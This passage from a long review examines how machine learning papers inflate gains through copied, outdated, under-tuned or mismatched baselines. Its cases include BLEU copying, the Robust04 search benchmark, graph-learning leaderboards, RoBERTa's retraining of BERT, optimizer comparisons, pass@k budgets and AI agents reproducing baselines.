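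Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations itself, applies its own tokenization and prints a short code recording the settings. Scores with the same code are comparable. Researchers who build grammatical parsers had avoided the problem for decades by all using the same scoring program.

Copying still became more common. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 machine translation papers from the main NLP conferences of 2010 to 2020. Papers rarely copied scores before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020, and not all of the papers that copied scores used SacreBLEU. The true share may be higher, because the study counted a score as copied only when there was evidence in the paper.

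*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a method for creating extra training examples of a rare category in tabular data. It found one paper whose baseline results exactly matched those of an earlier paper on all nine datasets they shared. The later paper says that it uses the same datasets, but not that it copied the results, so a reader would assume that its authors had run everything under the same conditions.

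Marie and colleagues also checked whether the compared systems had used the same data, but only in papers with copied scores. In 38.5% of papers from 2019 and 2020, researchers concluded that their method was better although the systems had used different data or prepared the same data differently. If both percentages are shares of all papers from those years, as they appear to be, nearly every paper that copied a score had this problem.

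Small differences in training data can change scores considerably. Many researchers drop very long sentences from the training set to save time, and few mention it. Marie and colleagues found that the same English–German system scored 30.9 BLEU when trained with a limit of 120 tokens per sentence and 26.6 with a limit of 60. A new method trained with the longer sentences could therefore appear about four points better than a copied baseline even if the method itself made no difference.

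Copying also rules out paired significance tests, because a table gives only the final scores. The share of the translation papers with a significance test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Marie and colleagues show why a large margin can't replace a test. They replaced one sentence in a Japanese–English system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. A significance test found no reliable difference between the two versions, since all but one of the sentences were identical, but anyone who saw only the scores would have thought one system far better.

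These problems often occur together. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied some scores from earlier papers, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems that used different data.

Published scores are hard to match in summarization as well as translation. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) re-ran models whose weights were public, and only one result came within 0.5 points of the published score on ROUGE, a word-overlap metric similar to BLEU. The paper advises researchers to reproduce a score before copying it.

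Scores for large language models depend on even more settings, such as the prompt and the temperature. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score, so there was usually nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A researcher who copies one of these scores could get a noticeably different margin by copying another, and the difference between them doesn't show which is wrong.

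### Competitors missing from the table

If the last good paper overlooked a strong system, papers that copy its table overlook it too. BERT initially missed a competing named entity system and added it within months, but researchers in other fields left out the best results for more than a decade.

Lin's example is Robust04, a collection of news articles with 249 search queries, which researchers have used since a 2004 competition to test search engines. The usual metric is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. For each relevant article in the ranked list, it takes the share of articles up to that point that are relevant, and averages these shares. The best system in 2004 scored 0.333. Lin discusses two 2018 papers whose new neural ranking methods scored at best 0.297 and 0.272. Both papers reported gains because they compared their methods with weaker systems. When Lin carefully tuned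 an older method, it matched the first neural method and beat the second.

Two papers could be exceptions, so for *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, collected every paper they could find from 2005 to 2018 that reported results on Robust04. They could extract average precision from 109 papers, 18 of them about neural methods. They compared these results with the best and the median system of 2004, and with RM3, an older method that adds words from the top search results to the query. They ran RM3 with its default settings.

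| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline scored below the 2004 median | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result was below the 2004 median | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result was below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |
| Best result was above the best system of 2004 | 6 (5.5%) | 0 |

Scores didn't rise over time. The highest, 0.369, dates from 2009, and no later paper in the collection came close. Yet most papers reported improvements over their own baselines. In 2009, a similar survey by Armstrong and others reached the same conclusion about the preceding decade.

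The table overstates the problem a little, because some of the 109 papers were about speed or other goals and didn't need a record score. It also covers only one test collection and ends in 2018. Still, a baseline below the median of a competition that was up to 14 years old is hard to justify in a paper that claims better search results.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether gains over weak baselines carry over to strong ones. They used five neural models to reorder the results of a well-tuned RM3 system, which scored 0.303. Only one model, DRMM, improved the score significantly, to 0.315. The paper that introduced DRMM had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, so the gain was about half as large on the stronger baseline. The other four models changed the score by less than 0.004 in either direction. These results apply to one software library's versions of the models. The gains were probably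 smaller because a new method often finds some of the same relevant articles that a better baseline already finds.

The choice of baseline matters even among very simple methods. A common baseline for summarization copies the first three sentences of the article. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* reports that, on one German dataset, this baseline scores 12 to 13 ROUGE points below other methods that are almost as simple. A paper that compared its new model only with the three-sentence baseline would therefore report a gain 12 to 13 points larger than if it had used those other methods.

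AI agents that write research papers make the same mistake. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that many of their papers compare mainly with older or easier baselines and miss the closest recent work. One paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but neither cited it nor compared with it.

### Baselines that had already scored higher

A table can include the right competitor but give an outdated score for it if someone has since trained the same method longer, or with better settings, and published a higher result. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) measures how often this happens in graph learning rather than NLP. Graph learning uses neural networks on data made up of linked items, such as papers that cite each other or atoms in a molecule.

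Ritzert used language models to read the results tables of 885 peer-reviewed papers and extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets. For each result, Ritzert checked whether another paper had already published a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers, this was true of at least one result.

The count depends on two sets of rules. The first covers which results belong to the same method. Ritzert trusts authors' names for their methods but ignores small additions, so "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" all count as the graph convolutional network, a standard older method. Names that indicate a different method stay separate. The task and metric must also match, and results from special settings, such as training on only a few examples, don't count.

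The other rules decide when a difference is significant:

| What the two results report | When the difference counts |
| --- | --- |
| Both give a standard deviation | Welch's t-test finds a difference at the 5% level |
| Only one gives a standard deviation | The other score lies outside its 95% confidence interval |
| Neither gives one | Any difference counts |

Welch's t-test compares two averages while allowing for different amounts of variation. Suppose a paper lists GCN at 70.0 when an earlier paper had reported 71.0, and both scores are averages of four runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5²/4 + 0.5²/4) = 0.35, so the scores are 2.8 standard errors apart. With so few runs, a gap of about 2.45 standard errors is needed for significance, so the lower score counts as outdated. A difference of 0.8 points wouldn't have been significant. Where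 Ritzert couldn't find the number of runs, the analysis uses four, which makes significant differences harder to find if there were actually more runs.

Other choices push the count up. If neither paper reports a standard deviation, a difference of 0.01 points counts, and about one paper in five still reports none. Ritzert also doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, and the papers average 31 results each. A paper with 31 comparisons, each with a 2.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Popular baselines are even more likely to be wrongly flagged, because dozens of papers may have published scores for them and some of those scores will be lucky.

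The share of individual results better shows how common the problem is. Of all comparable results, 16.8% were significantly below a score that another paper had already published, which is more than a 2.5% false alarm rate can explain. The share rises to 24.8% if later papers count too, but authors can't be blamed for missing scores that didn't exist yet.

Ritzert also measured how much the outdated scores matter, using

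|score in the paper − better published score| / |score in the paper − best score of any method|

Suppose a paper lists a baseline at 70, although an earlier paper reached 74 with the same method, and the best method on the dataset scores 78. The better score closes half of the 8-point gap between the listed baseline and the best method. A new method that scores 76 would appear to beat the baseline by 6 points when its real lead is 2. In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert measured, the better score closed at least half the gap. The share ranged from 26.2% on citation network datasets to 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark. On one dataset in that benchmark, a plain GCN now has the best result, though the benchmark's creators had listed it with a much lower score.

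Some of the gaps may not be real. Ritzert acknowledges that the leaderboard may merge results from different evaluation protocols, despite rules that exclude outliers and known mismatches. A higher score may then come from an easier test, a problem that also affects copied BLEU scores in translation. Methods with the same name can also differ, for example if one group adds connections between a GCN's layers without renaming it.

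Errors in reading the tables are probably a smaller concern. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the system extracted only 63.9% of the results it should have. It also covers only papers with publicly available source files. It will therefore sometimes miss a better earlier score, which makes the count too low.

An author may report an outdated baseline score because they copied an old number or because they re-ran the method with poor settings. Ritzert doesn't report these cases separately, so the study can't show which is more common.

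Outdated baselines were less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a leaderboard that its organisers maintain by hand. Ritzert attributes this to how easily authors can look up the best scores there. That is plausible, but the benchmark's fixed data splits and scoring code may also contribute, because they leave less room for protocols to differ.

The same collection shows how often graph-learning papers leave out a simple baseline, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network that ignores the links between items. In 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, an older dataset, no graph method beat the best known MLP score. Ritzert used the best MLP score to date, so some of the papers were written before it was known.

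### The evidence for NLP

Nobody appears to have made the same count for NLP. The closest recent study, *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), examines whether scores are copied, not whether they are out of date. In a random sample of 40 technical reports for open-weight language models, 22 took some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports. Only 8 re-ran the competing models under the same conditions as the new model.

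Two language models read every report, and a third settled their disagreements. A script checked that each quotation they gave as evidence appeared in the report, but not that they had interpreted it correctly. The first two models agreed well on which reports copied scores. The sample is small, but 55% of the reports copied scores, a higher share than Marie and colleagues found among translation papers from 2019 and 2020.

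Other recent studies measure the age of the models that researchers test. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare large language models. The median model was 474 days old when the publication appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old, up from 15.8% in 2023. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras (2026) likewise found that evaluations in applied fields often test models that others have already surpassed. Only 18.4% of the full papers state when the tests took place.

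Some papers have good reason to test an old model. For example, a study of how people used GPT-4 in 2024 has to test GPT-4. But a paper that compares its new method with a two-year-old model has the same problem as the search papers that used weak baselines. These studies don't separate the two cases, so they don't show how often NLP papers use outdated baselines.

### Papers with Code

For several years, researchers who wanted to know the best published score usually looked at Papers with Code. The website, launched in 2018, linked papers to their code and sorted their results into leaderboards by task, dataset and metric. Coursera, citing one of the site's creators, puts its size at more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. In February 2025, *League* still described Papers with Code and NLP-progress as invaluable for keeping up with the state of the art.

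Meta, which had acquired Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the leaderboards are gone. CodeSOTA presents itself as a successor, so it is not a neutral source, but other sources also report the closure.

Coursera reports that the data remains publicly available, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible with the Support of the Community* (2026) lists historical results tables and leaderboards among the information that nobody can fully recover. Even a complete copy would stop at July 2025, so a researcher using it today would miss more than a year of results.

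In May 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face relaunched PapersWithCode at a new address. Rogge's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) reported that the site had about 3,000 evaluations one week after the launch. AI agents read the papers and fill in the leaderboards, and Rogge wrote that he was checking the results himself for the time being.

Automatic extraction has improved enough to make this practical. *AxCell* (2020), a program that extracts results from papers, was tested on a set of NLP papers and got the task, dataset, metric and score all correct for only 27.4% of the results it extracted. Ritzert's 99.2% comes from a different and narrower test, but the difference is very large.

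A leaderboard assembled from papers helps authors find a missing competitor or a newer score, but it doesn't make the scores comparable, because each was measured under its own paper's protocol. Lin's proposal for search research would also make them comparable by having researchers submit their programs to a leaderboard that runs them on hidden test data, much as Stanford did for SQuAD. EvaluatIR, an earlier site for search research, collected only systems' output, and few people used it. Lin concluded that a better website wouldn't be enough unless conferences also stopped accepting weak baselines.

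## Baselines given less tuning, data or computation

Even an up-to-date baseline score, measured under the right protocol and copied correctly, can be lower than the method could reach. Neural models have hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. Researchers usually train a model with several combinations of settings and keep the one with the best development score. If they try a hundred combinations for their own method and five for the baseline, part of the reported gain probably comes from the 95 extra trials. Giving their own method more training text or computation can also increase the reported gain.

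### The expected best score after a number of trials

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to separate a method's performance from the effort put into tuning it. Researchers would report the best score they should expect after one tuning trial, two trials and so on, rather than only the best score they found. They can calculate these expected scores from trials they have already run, as long as they chose the settings at random.

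Suppose they ran *N* trials and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. If they had run only *n* trials, the chance that the *k*-th lowest score would have been their best is

(*k* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ

Multiplying each score by its chance and adding up the results gives the expected best score.

In a made-up example, two methods get five trials each. Method A, which is sensitive to its settings, scores 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88, while the steadier method B scores 84.5, 84.8, 85.0, 85.2 and 85.5. With two trials of method A, the chance that the best score is 88 is 1 − (4/5)² = 36%. The chances for the other scores, from 86 down to 80, are 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%, so the expected best score is 85.6.

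| Trials | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| 2 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| 5 | 87.2 | 85.4 |

Method A is better than method B with two or more trials, but worse with one. A paper that gave A five trials and B one would report a gain of 2.2 points, although B leads by a point when both get one trial. A with five trials would also show a gain of 3.2 points over A with one.

The same reversal happens with real models. Dodge and colleagues trained a small neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each word or phrase, on the five-grade film review task SST-5. They tried 50 random settings for each. The network's best development accuracy was 40.5% and the regression's was 39.8%, so a normal paper would report the network as better. But with fewer than ten trials, the regression had the higher expected score. It also trained in 1.6 seconds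 on an ordinary processor, while the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, so the regression would keep its lead for longer if the budget were measured in time.

They also estimated how many tuning trials it takes to match published scores. For BiDAF, a question-answering model that many SQuAD papers used as a baseline, the expected best score under random search matched the published one after 55 trials, or about 18 days on one GPU. A researcher who retrains BiDAF with five trials would probably get a lower score and could then report a gain over that score. For the four models in a paper on SciTail, a science dataset similar to SNLI, matching the published scores took from 2 trials for a simple word-overlap baseline to 20 for the model the paper proposed. With more trials, every model beat its published score, and which model scored highest depended on the number of trials.

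Papers rarely give enough information to show whether a baseline was tuned less than the new model. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a major NLP conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of settings searched. The BERT paper doesn't give its tuning budget either.

An unequal number of tuning trials makes a result ambiguous only when the method with more trials wins, because either the method or the extra trials could be the reason. If the method with fewer trials wins, giving it more would not change the result. Dodge and colleagues point out that equal numbers of trials aren't necessarily fair either, because researchers already know good ranges of settings for popular models and one trial can take much more computation for one model than for another.

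Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula is biased and tends to give values that are too low. In the example, it gives 87.2 for five trials of method A, although the best of the five was 88, because the calculation allows the same trial to come up twice. For two trials it gives 85.6, while averaging over all pairs of different trials gives 86.0. However, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An unbiased estimate can vary more from one set of trials to the next.

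### RoBERTa: BERT with a better training recipe

BERT's large gains in October 2018 made it the standard baseline, and new models soon reported gains over it. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) examined how much better BERT could have performed. They kept its architecture and main training task, predicting hidden words, and changed the rest of the training procedure.

They started with the smaller BERT and tested several changes separately. The scores are for development sets, and the batch size is the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update.

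| Part of the recipe | BERT | RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of hidden words | fixed in advance, each version reused about four times | new every time | 78.3 → 78.7 | 84.3 → 84.0 |
| Second task, predicting whether one text follows another | included | dropped | 78.7 → 79.1 | 84.0 → 84.7 |
| Batch size | 256 | about 8,000 | not reported | 84.7 → 84.6 |

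Each of these changes has little effect alone. Larger batches mainly speed up training, since many GPUs can share the work, and a batch of about 2,000 also scored slightly higher on MNLI, at 85.2. Devlin and colleagues had found that dropping the second task hurt BERT. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment may have removed the task but kept the input format designed for it.

RoBERTa's copy of the smaller BERT kept the original's fixed choice of hidden words and its next-sentence prediction task, and scored 78.3 on SQuAD 2.0, against 76.3 for the original. The RoBERTa team had tuned the learning rate and a few other optimization settings for this copy. They also trained it on full-length sequences throughout, whereas BERT had used shorter ones for the first 90% of its training.

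They then trained the large model in stages. The third column is calculated from the batch sizes and the number of updates.

| Model | Training text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | books and Wikipedia | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa | books and Wikipedia | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa | ten times as much | 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
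| RoBERTa | ten times as much | 2.5 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa | ten times as much | 4.1 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

On SQuAD 2.0, 5.5 of the 7.6 points came from training on BERT's own text with the new recipe, though the model also processed about three times as many sequences. Using ten times as much text with the same amount of training added only 0.4 points, and training five times as long then added 1.7. The extra text may have added little because it was introduced before the longer training that a model needs to make use of it.

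Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". Even the model from their longest run would probably have improved with more training, because it showed no sign of overfitting, or fitting the training text so closely that it does worse on new text. The first RoBERTa run in the table took about a day on 1,024 GPUs. At that speed the last would have taken about five days, so few research groups could have produced this baseline.

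On the GLUE test sets, RoBERTa averaged 88.5 in July 2019, the highest score on the leaderboard at the time, against 88.4 for XLNet. That gap is worth little more than one correct answer on WNLI, so the two were practically tied. BERT's average had been 80.5, but the eight-point gap to RoBERTa isn't a fair measure of the better training recipe, because the RoBERTa entry combined five to seven models per task. Like other recent entries, it also treated QNLI as a ranking problem, where the system picks the best of several candidate sentences, which is much easier than judging each one alone. On the development sets, with single models and the original QNLI task, RoBERTa beat the large BERT on all eight tasks for which Devlin and colleagues reported scores, by 4.9 points on average.

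### The claims made between BERT and RoBERTa

XLNet (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) was the strongest candidate to replace BERT. It was trained to predict words in many different orders, so it learns from context on both sides without hiding any words behind a placeholder. *A Survey of Task-Based Machine Learning Content Extraction Services for VIDINT* (2022) says that in June 2019 XLNet was reported as better than BERT on 20 tasks and as the best system on 18 of them. But the best XLNet model had trained on nearly ten times as much text as BERT and processed four times as many sequences. It scored 88.8 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, 7.0 points above BERT but 0.6 below the longest-trained RoBERTa.

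The large models don't allow a comparison at equal computation, but the smaller ones do. Liu and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller BERT on books and Wikipedia, with a batch size of 256 and a million updates, and compared them with the published XLNet of the same size. These are development scores for the original BERT, for their best version without the second training task, and for the XLNet version that did best on SQuAD 2.0:

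| Task | Published BERT | Retrained BERT | XLNet | XLNet's lead over published BERT | XLNet's lead over retrained BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| MNLI | 84.3 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 | −0.1 | 0 |
| RACE (school reading exams) | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

About two thirds of XLNet's lead on SQuAD 2.0 and RACE disappears when BERT is trained with the better recipe, but XLNet still leads on three of the four tasks. Its training objective may therefore have been slightly better than BERT's. Results for the large models also suggest this. When XLNet trained on books and Wikipedia with BERT's batch size and number of updates, it scored 87.8 on SQuAD 2.0, against 87.3 for the RoBERTa model that processed three times as many sequences.

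In the RoBERTa paper, Liu and colleagues write that BERT's objective is "competitive" with newer ones, and note in a footnote that the rival methods might also improve with more tuning. Because they improved only BERT's training, their results can't show that its objective is as good as XLNet's given equal effort, but they do remove much of the evidence that it is worse. They also weaken the evidence from other papers that measured a gain over the 2018 BERT while using more text or training, and later papers needed RoBERTa as a baseline.

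The abstract of the revised XLNet paper is more careful. It still reports better results than BERT on 20 tasks, but adds the qualifier "under comparable experiment settings" and no longer includes the number of state-of-the-art results.

### Older methods that won after retuning

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the LSTM, a 1997 network that reads text one word at a time, and two newer designs with better published results. These were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which came from an automated search through thousands of designs. An automatic tuner tried about 1,500 combinations of settings for a model. The models had to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. They were scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at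 each step, so lower is better.

| Design | Published perplexity (parameters) | After retuning (24 million parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

After retuning, the LSTM improved by more than 10 points and went from last to first, while the RHN improved by about 3. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. They call this extra tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a model. Researchers run their own design many times until it works, but run the baseline only to get a number for the table. The 1.4-point gap between the LSTM and NAS is larger than the 1.0 points that Melis and colleagues consider a reliable difference on this data.

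A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on the second dataset, Wikitext-2, with the settings that had worked best on the Penn Treebank. Tuning it on Wikitext-2 improved the score to 65.9. Earlier papers had reused their Penn Treebank settings on Wikitext-2. On a third dataset, the retuned models didn't beat the published record, probably because they trained for only about a tenth as long as the record holder.

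In *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification*, Adhikari, Ram and colleagues (2019) applied this lesson to sorting documents by topic or rating. Their baseline was a one-layer LSTM that reads text in both directions. To reduce overfitting, they added regularization, such as randomly leaving out words during training. They compared this baseline with more elaborate networks, most of which they reimplemented from scratch, and averaged results over five runs.

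The simple model had the best average on two of the four datasets. On IMDB film reviews it reached 52.8% accuracy, compared with a published 49.4% for HAN, a network that processes words and sentences at separate levels. Adhikari and colleagues' own version of HAN scored 51.2%, so more than half of the apparent 3.4-point gain came from the weaker published baseline or from different data splits. On Yelp reviews the published HAN score was higher, at 70.5% against 68.7%, and again the splits differed. On a set of scientific abstracts, the simple model averaged 70.5 F1, just below a published 71.0 that the researchers could not reproduce with the original code.

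An even older method, the support vector machine, scored 86.1 F1 on Reuters news articles with its default settings. That beat three of the four neural competitors and was within a tenth of a point of the fourth. Adhikari and colleagues say they tuned the neural baselines, but they list only the settings they chose, not how many they tried, so readers can't check whether the tuning effort was equal.

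### Why few researchers improve an old method

*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) gives a striking example from recommender systems, which predict what users will like. It uses the MovieLens 10M benchmark of ten million film ratings, where methods are compared by the root mean square error (RMSE) of their predicted ratings, and lower is better. One old method, Bayesian matrix factorization, describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating.

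| Method | RMSE |
| --- | --- |
| Bayesian matrix factorization, as reported by other researchers | 0.8197 |
| Best new method of 2013 | 0.7815 |
| Best new method of 2017 | 0.7634 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization, run by Rendle and colleagues | 0.7633 |
| The same with extensions from about ten years earlier | 0.7485 |

When run well, the old method matched the best result of five years of research. With its extensions, it beat that result by 0.015, almost as much as the new methods had gained between 2013 and 2017.

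These papers had followed the usual rules by searching for good settings and reporting standard deviations, and the differences were statistically significant. For one published result of the Bayesian baseline, the standard deviation was 0.0004, while the error from running it badly was about 0.056, more than a hundred times as large. A significance test measures the variation within one setup, so it can't detect a baseline that is consistently set up badly.

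Rendle and colleagues tried only eight combinations of learning rate and regularization for a non-Bayesian version of matrix factorization. They reached an error of 0.7720, while other researchers had reported 0.803 and 0.8256 for essentially the same method. They knew from earlier work which ranges to try and that longer user and item vectors give better predictions. Counting trials, as Dodge and colleagues propose, would not account for that earlier work.

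Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. Reviewers look for novelty, so a researcher who gets a good score from a known method has little to publish. The Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009, rewarded low error regardless of method. Competitors therefore kept improving plain matrix factorization, and its published error on the contest data fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. The leading teams' combined methods improved by about as much in a year of the contest. The contest's best methods were also the best on MovieLens ten years later.

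They recommend shared benchmarks where the whole community improves the baselines, instead of expecting each paper to run many baselines from scratch. They also say the newer methods might improve with better tuning. Liu and colleagues say the same about BERT's rivals.

### Under-tuned baselines in training large language models

Comparisons of optimizers for training today's language models have the same problem. An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into updates of the model's weights, and the usual baseline is AdamW. Papers often claim that a new optimizer reaches the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as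 large as most of the claimed speedups.

They then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, separately for each model size up to about 500 million parameters. The best were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW for small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Most of the speedups were smaller than the optimizers' inventors had reported.

Giving every optimizer the same settings can still be unfair to the baseline, because the best value for one optimizer can be bad for another. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline and calls for a comparable tuning budget for every optimizer.

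### Equal budgets for reasoning models

A language model can also get extra computation when it answers the test questions. Benchmarks often report pass@*k*, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. If a paper reports pass@5 for its new model and pass@1 for the baseline, it can show a gain of 53 points even if the two models are identical.

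Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that such mismatches inflate the gains from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. They tested many models with the same prompts and answer-checking program, and reported each model's average accuracy over 32 independent attempts per question. Four of the models were built on the same small version of DeepSeek-R1 as those that Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated. That version scored 31.2% on AIME'24 in the new test.

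| Model | Developers' score | Score at equal budget | Lead over the starting model at equal budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | −0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 7.4 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v1 | 48.1 | 45.6 | 14.5 |

The gain on this benchmark disappears for Open-RS3 and STILL-3 but is large for DeepScaleR and Nemotron. Longer answers don't explain the large gains, since the median answer on AIME'24 was about 16,400 tokens for the starting model, 9,800 for DeepScaleR and 7,800 for Nemotron.

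The evidence for inflated scores is weaker than the table suggests. In six of the 14 pairs of scores that Tu and colleagues list, the re-measured score was higher than the reported one. Some developers had already averaged 32 or 64 attempts, so their budgets don't explain the differences, and changes in prompts and dataset versions also moved the scores. Tu and colleagues estimate that seeds and settings alone can move a score on AIME'24 by 3 to 5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured a 6.0-point lead for STILL-3 on the same questions, so two careful evaluations at equal budgets can disagree.

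A larger mismatch can arise when a model has a "thinking" mode that lets it reason at length before answering. Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of Qwen3-4B trained further with reinforcement learning, scored 79.9% on AIME'24 with thinking on. Qwen3-4B scored 72.4% with thinking on and 21.9% with it off. The gain is 7.5 points with thinking on for both models and 58 points with it on only for Polaris.

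Tu and colleagues recommend that papers report the number of attempts for both models, plot accuracy against that number and use at least three seeds. They still consider this kind of reinforcement learning effective.

### AI agents that improve on reproduced baselines

Strong baselines are hard to produce mainly because they take people's time, and AI agents can now do part of this work. In *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI and two universities had AI agents turn recent papers from 18 fields into small, automatically scored research tasks. One agent reimplemented each paper's method from the paper and the task materials, and the score of that reimplementation became the reproduced baseline. Four AI models then tried to beat it, each in three successive sessions of up to an hour.

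At least one model beat the reproduced baseline in 68 of 120 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol did so in 65, Claude Opus 5 in 63, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 54 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 24. Only 5% of the winning sessions consisted entirely of parameter tuning. The other 95% included changes to the method or other work, such as repairing a program that didn't run. Tuning was part of 34% of the winning sessions for Opus 5 and 77% for Haiku 4.5. A language model classified the sessions, and no human checked its labels.

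Many of the beaten baselines were weak. On a scale where the starting program scores 0 and a target near the best possible result scores 1, the median baseline scored 0.46 in tasks where a model won and 0.76 in the others. The budgets were also unequal, with up to twelve sessions per task to beat one reproduced baseline. Wang and colleagues simplified the tasks to fit a small computing budget, so a win doesn't mean an agent improved on the original paper.

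A faithful reimplementation is often not a strong baseline, and researchers proposing a new method can test whether it is by having an agent try to improve it for a few hours. A method that beats the first reimplementation by a small margin may lose to the improved version. Agents need supervision for this because they also accept improvements that are due to chance. In the sessions where the logs allowed a check, 44% of the improvements that Opus 5 accepted and 73% of those that Haiku 4.5 accepted were smaller than the standard error of the score. The final comparison therefore needs test data that the agent hasn't used.

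The saving is greatest where one trial takes minutes. Only six of the 180 tasks in the main collection, from which the 120 came, are in machine learning, and none required anything like training a large language model. An agent could have suggested RoBERTa's changes to BERT's training in an hour, but testing them at full size would still have taken about 5,000 GPU-days.

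## Re-run baselines that come out too low

Researchers who re-run the baseline don't depend on old scores, and they can test both systems on the same data with the same scoring code. But they may run the baseline less well than its developers did. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) covers studies that tried to repeat an earlier experiment under the same conditions, and compares 549 pairs of original and repeated scores from 34 pairs of papers.

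| Result of the re-run | Score pairs | Share of the 513 pairs with two scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No score, for instance because the code didn't run | 36 | |
| Same as the original | 77 | 15% |
| Higher than the original | 178 | 35% |
| Lower than the original | 258 | 50% |

The paper gives the share of identical scores as 14.03% of the 513, but that is 77 out of all 549.

About two in five of the scores that didn't match were within 1% of the original, but about a quarter were off by more than 5%. On a score of 80, a 5% difference is 4 points, which is more than ELMo's margin over the previous best on any of its six tasks.

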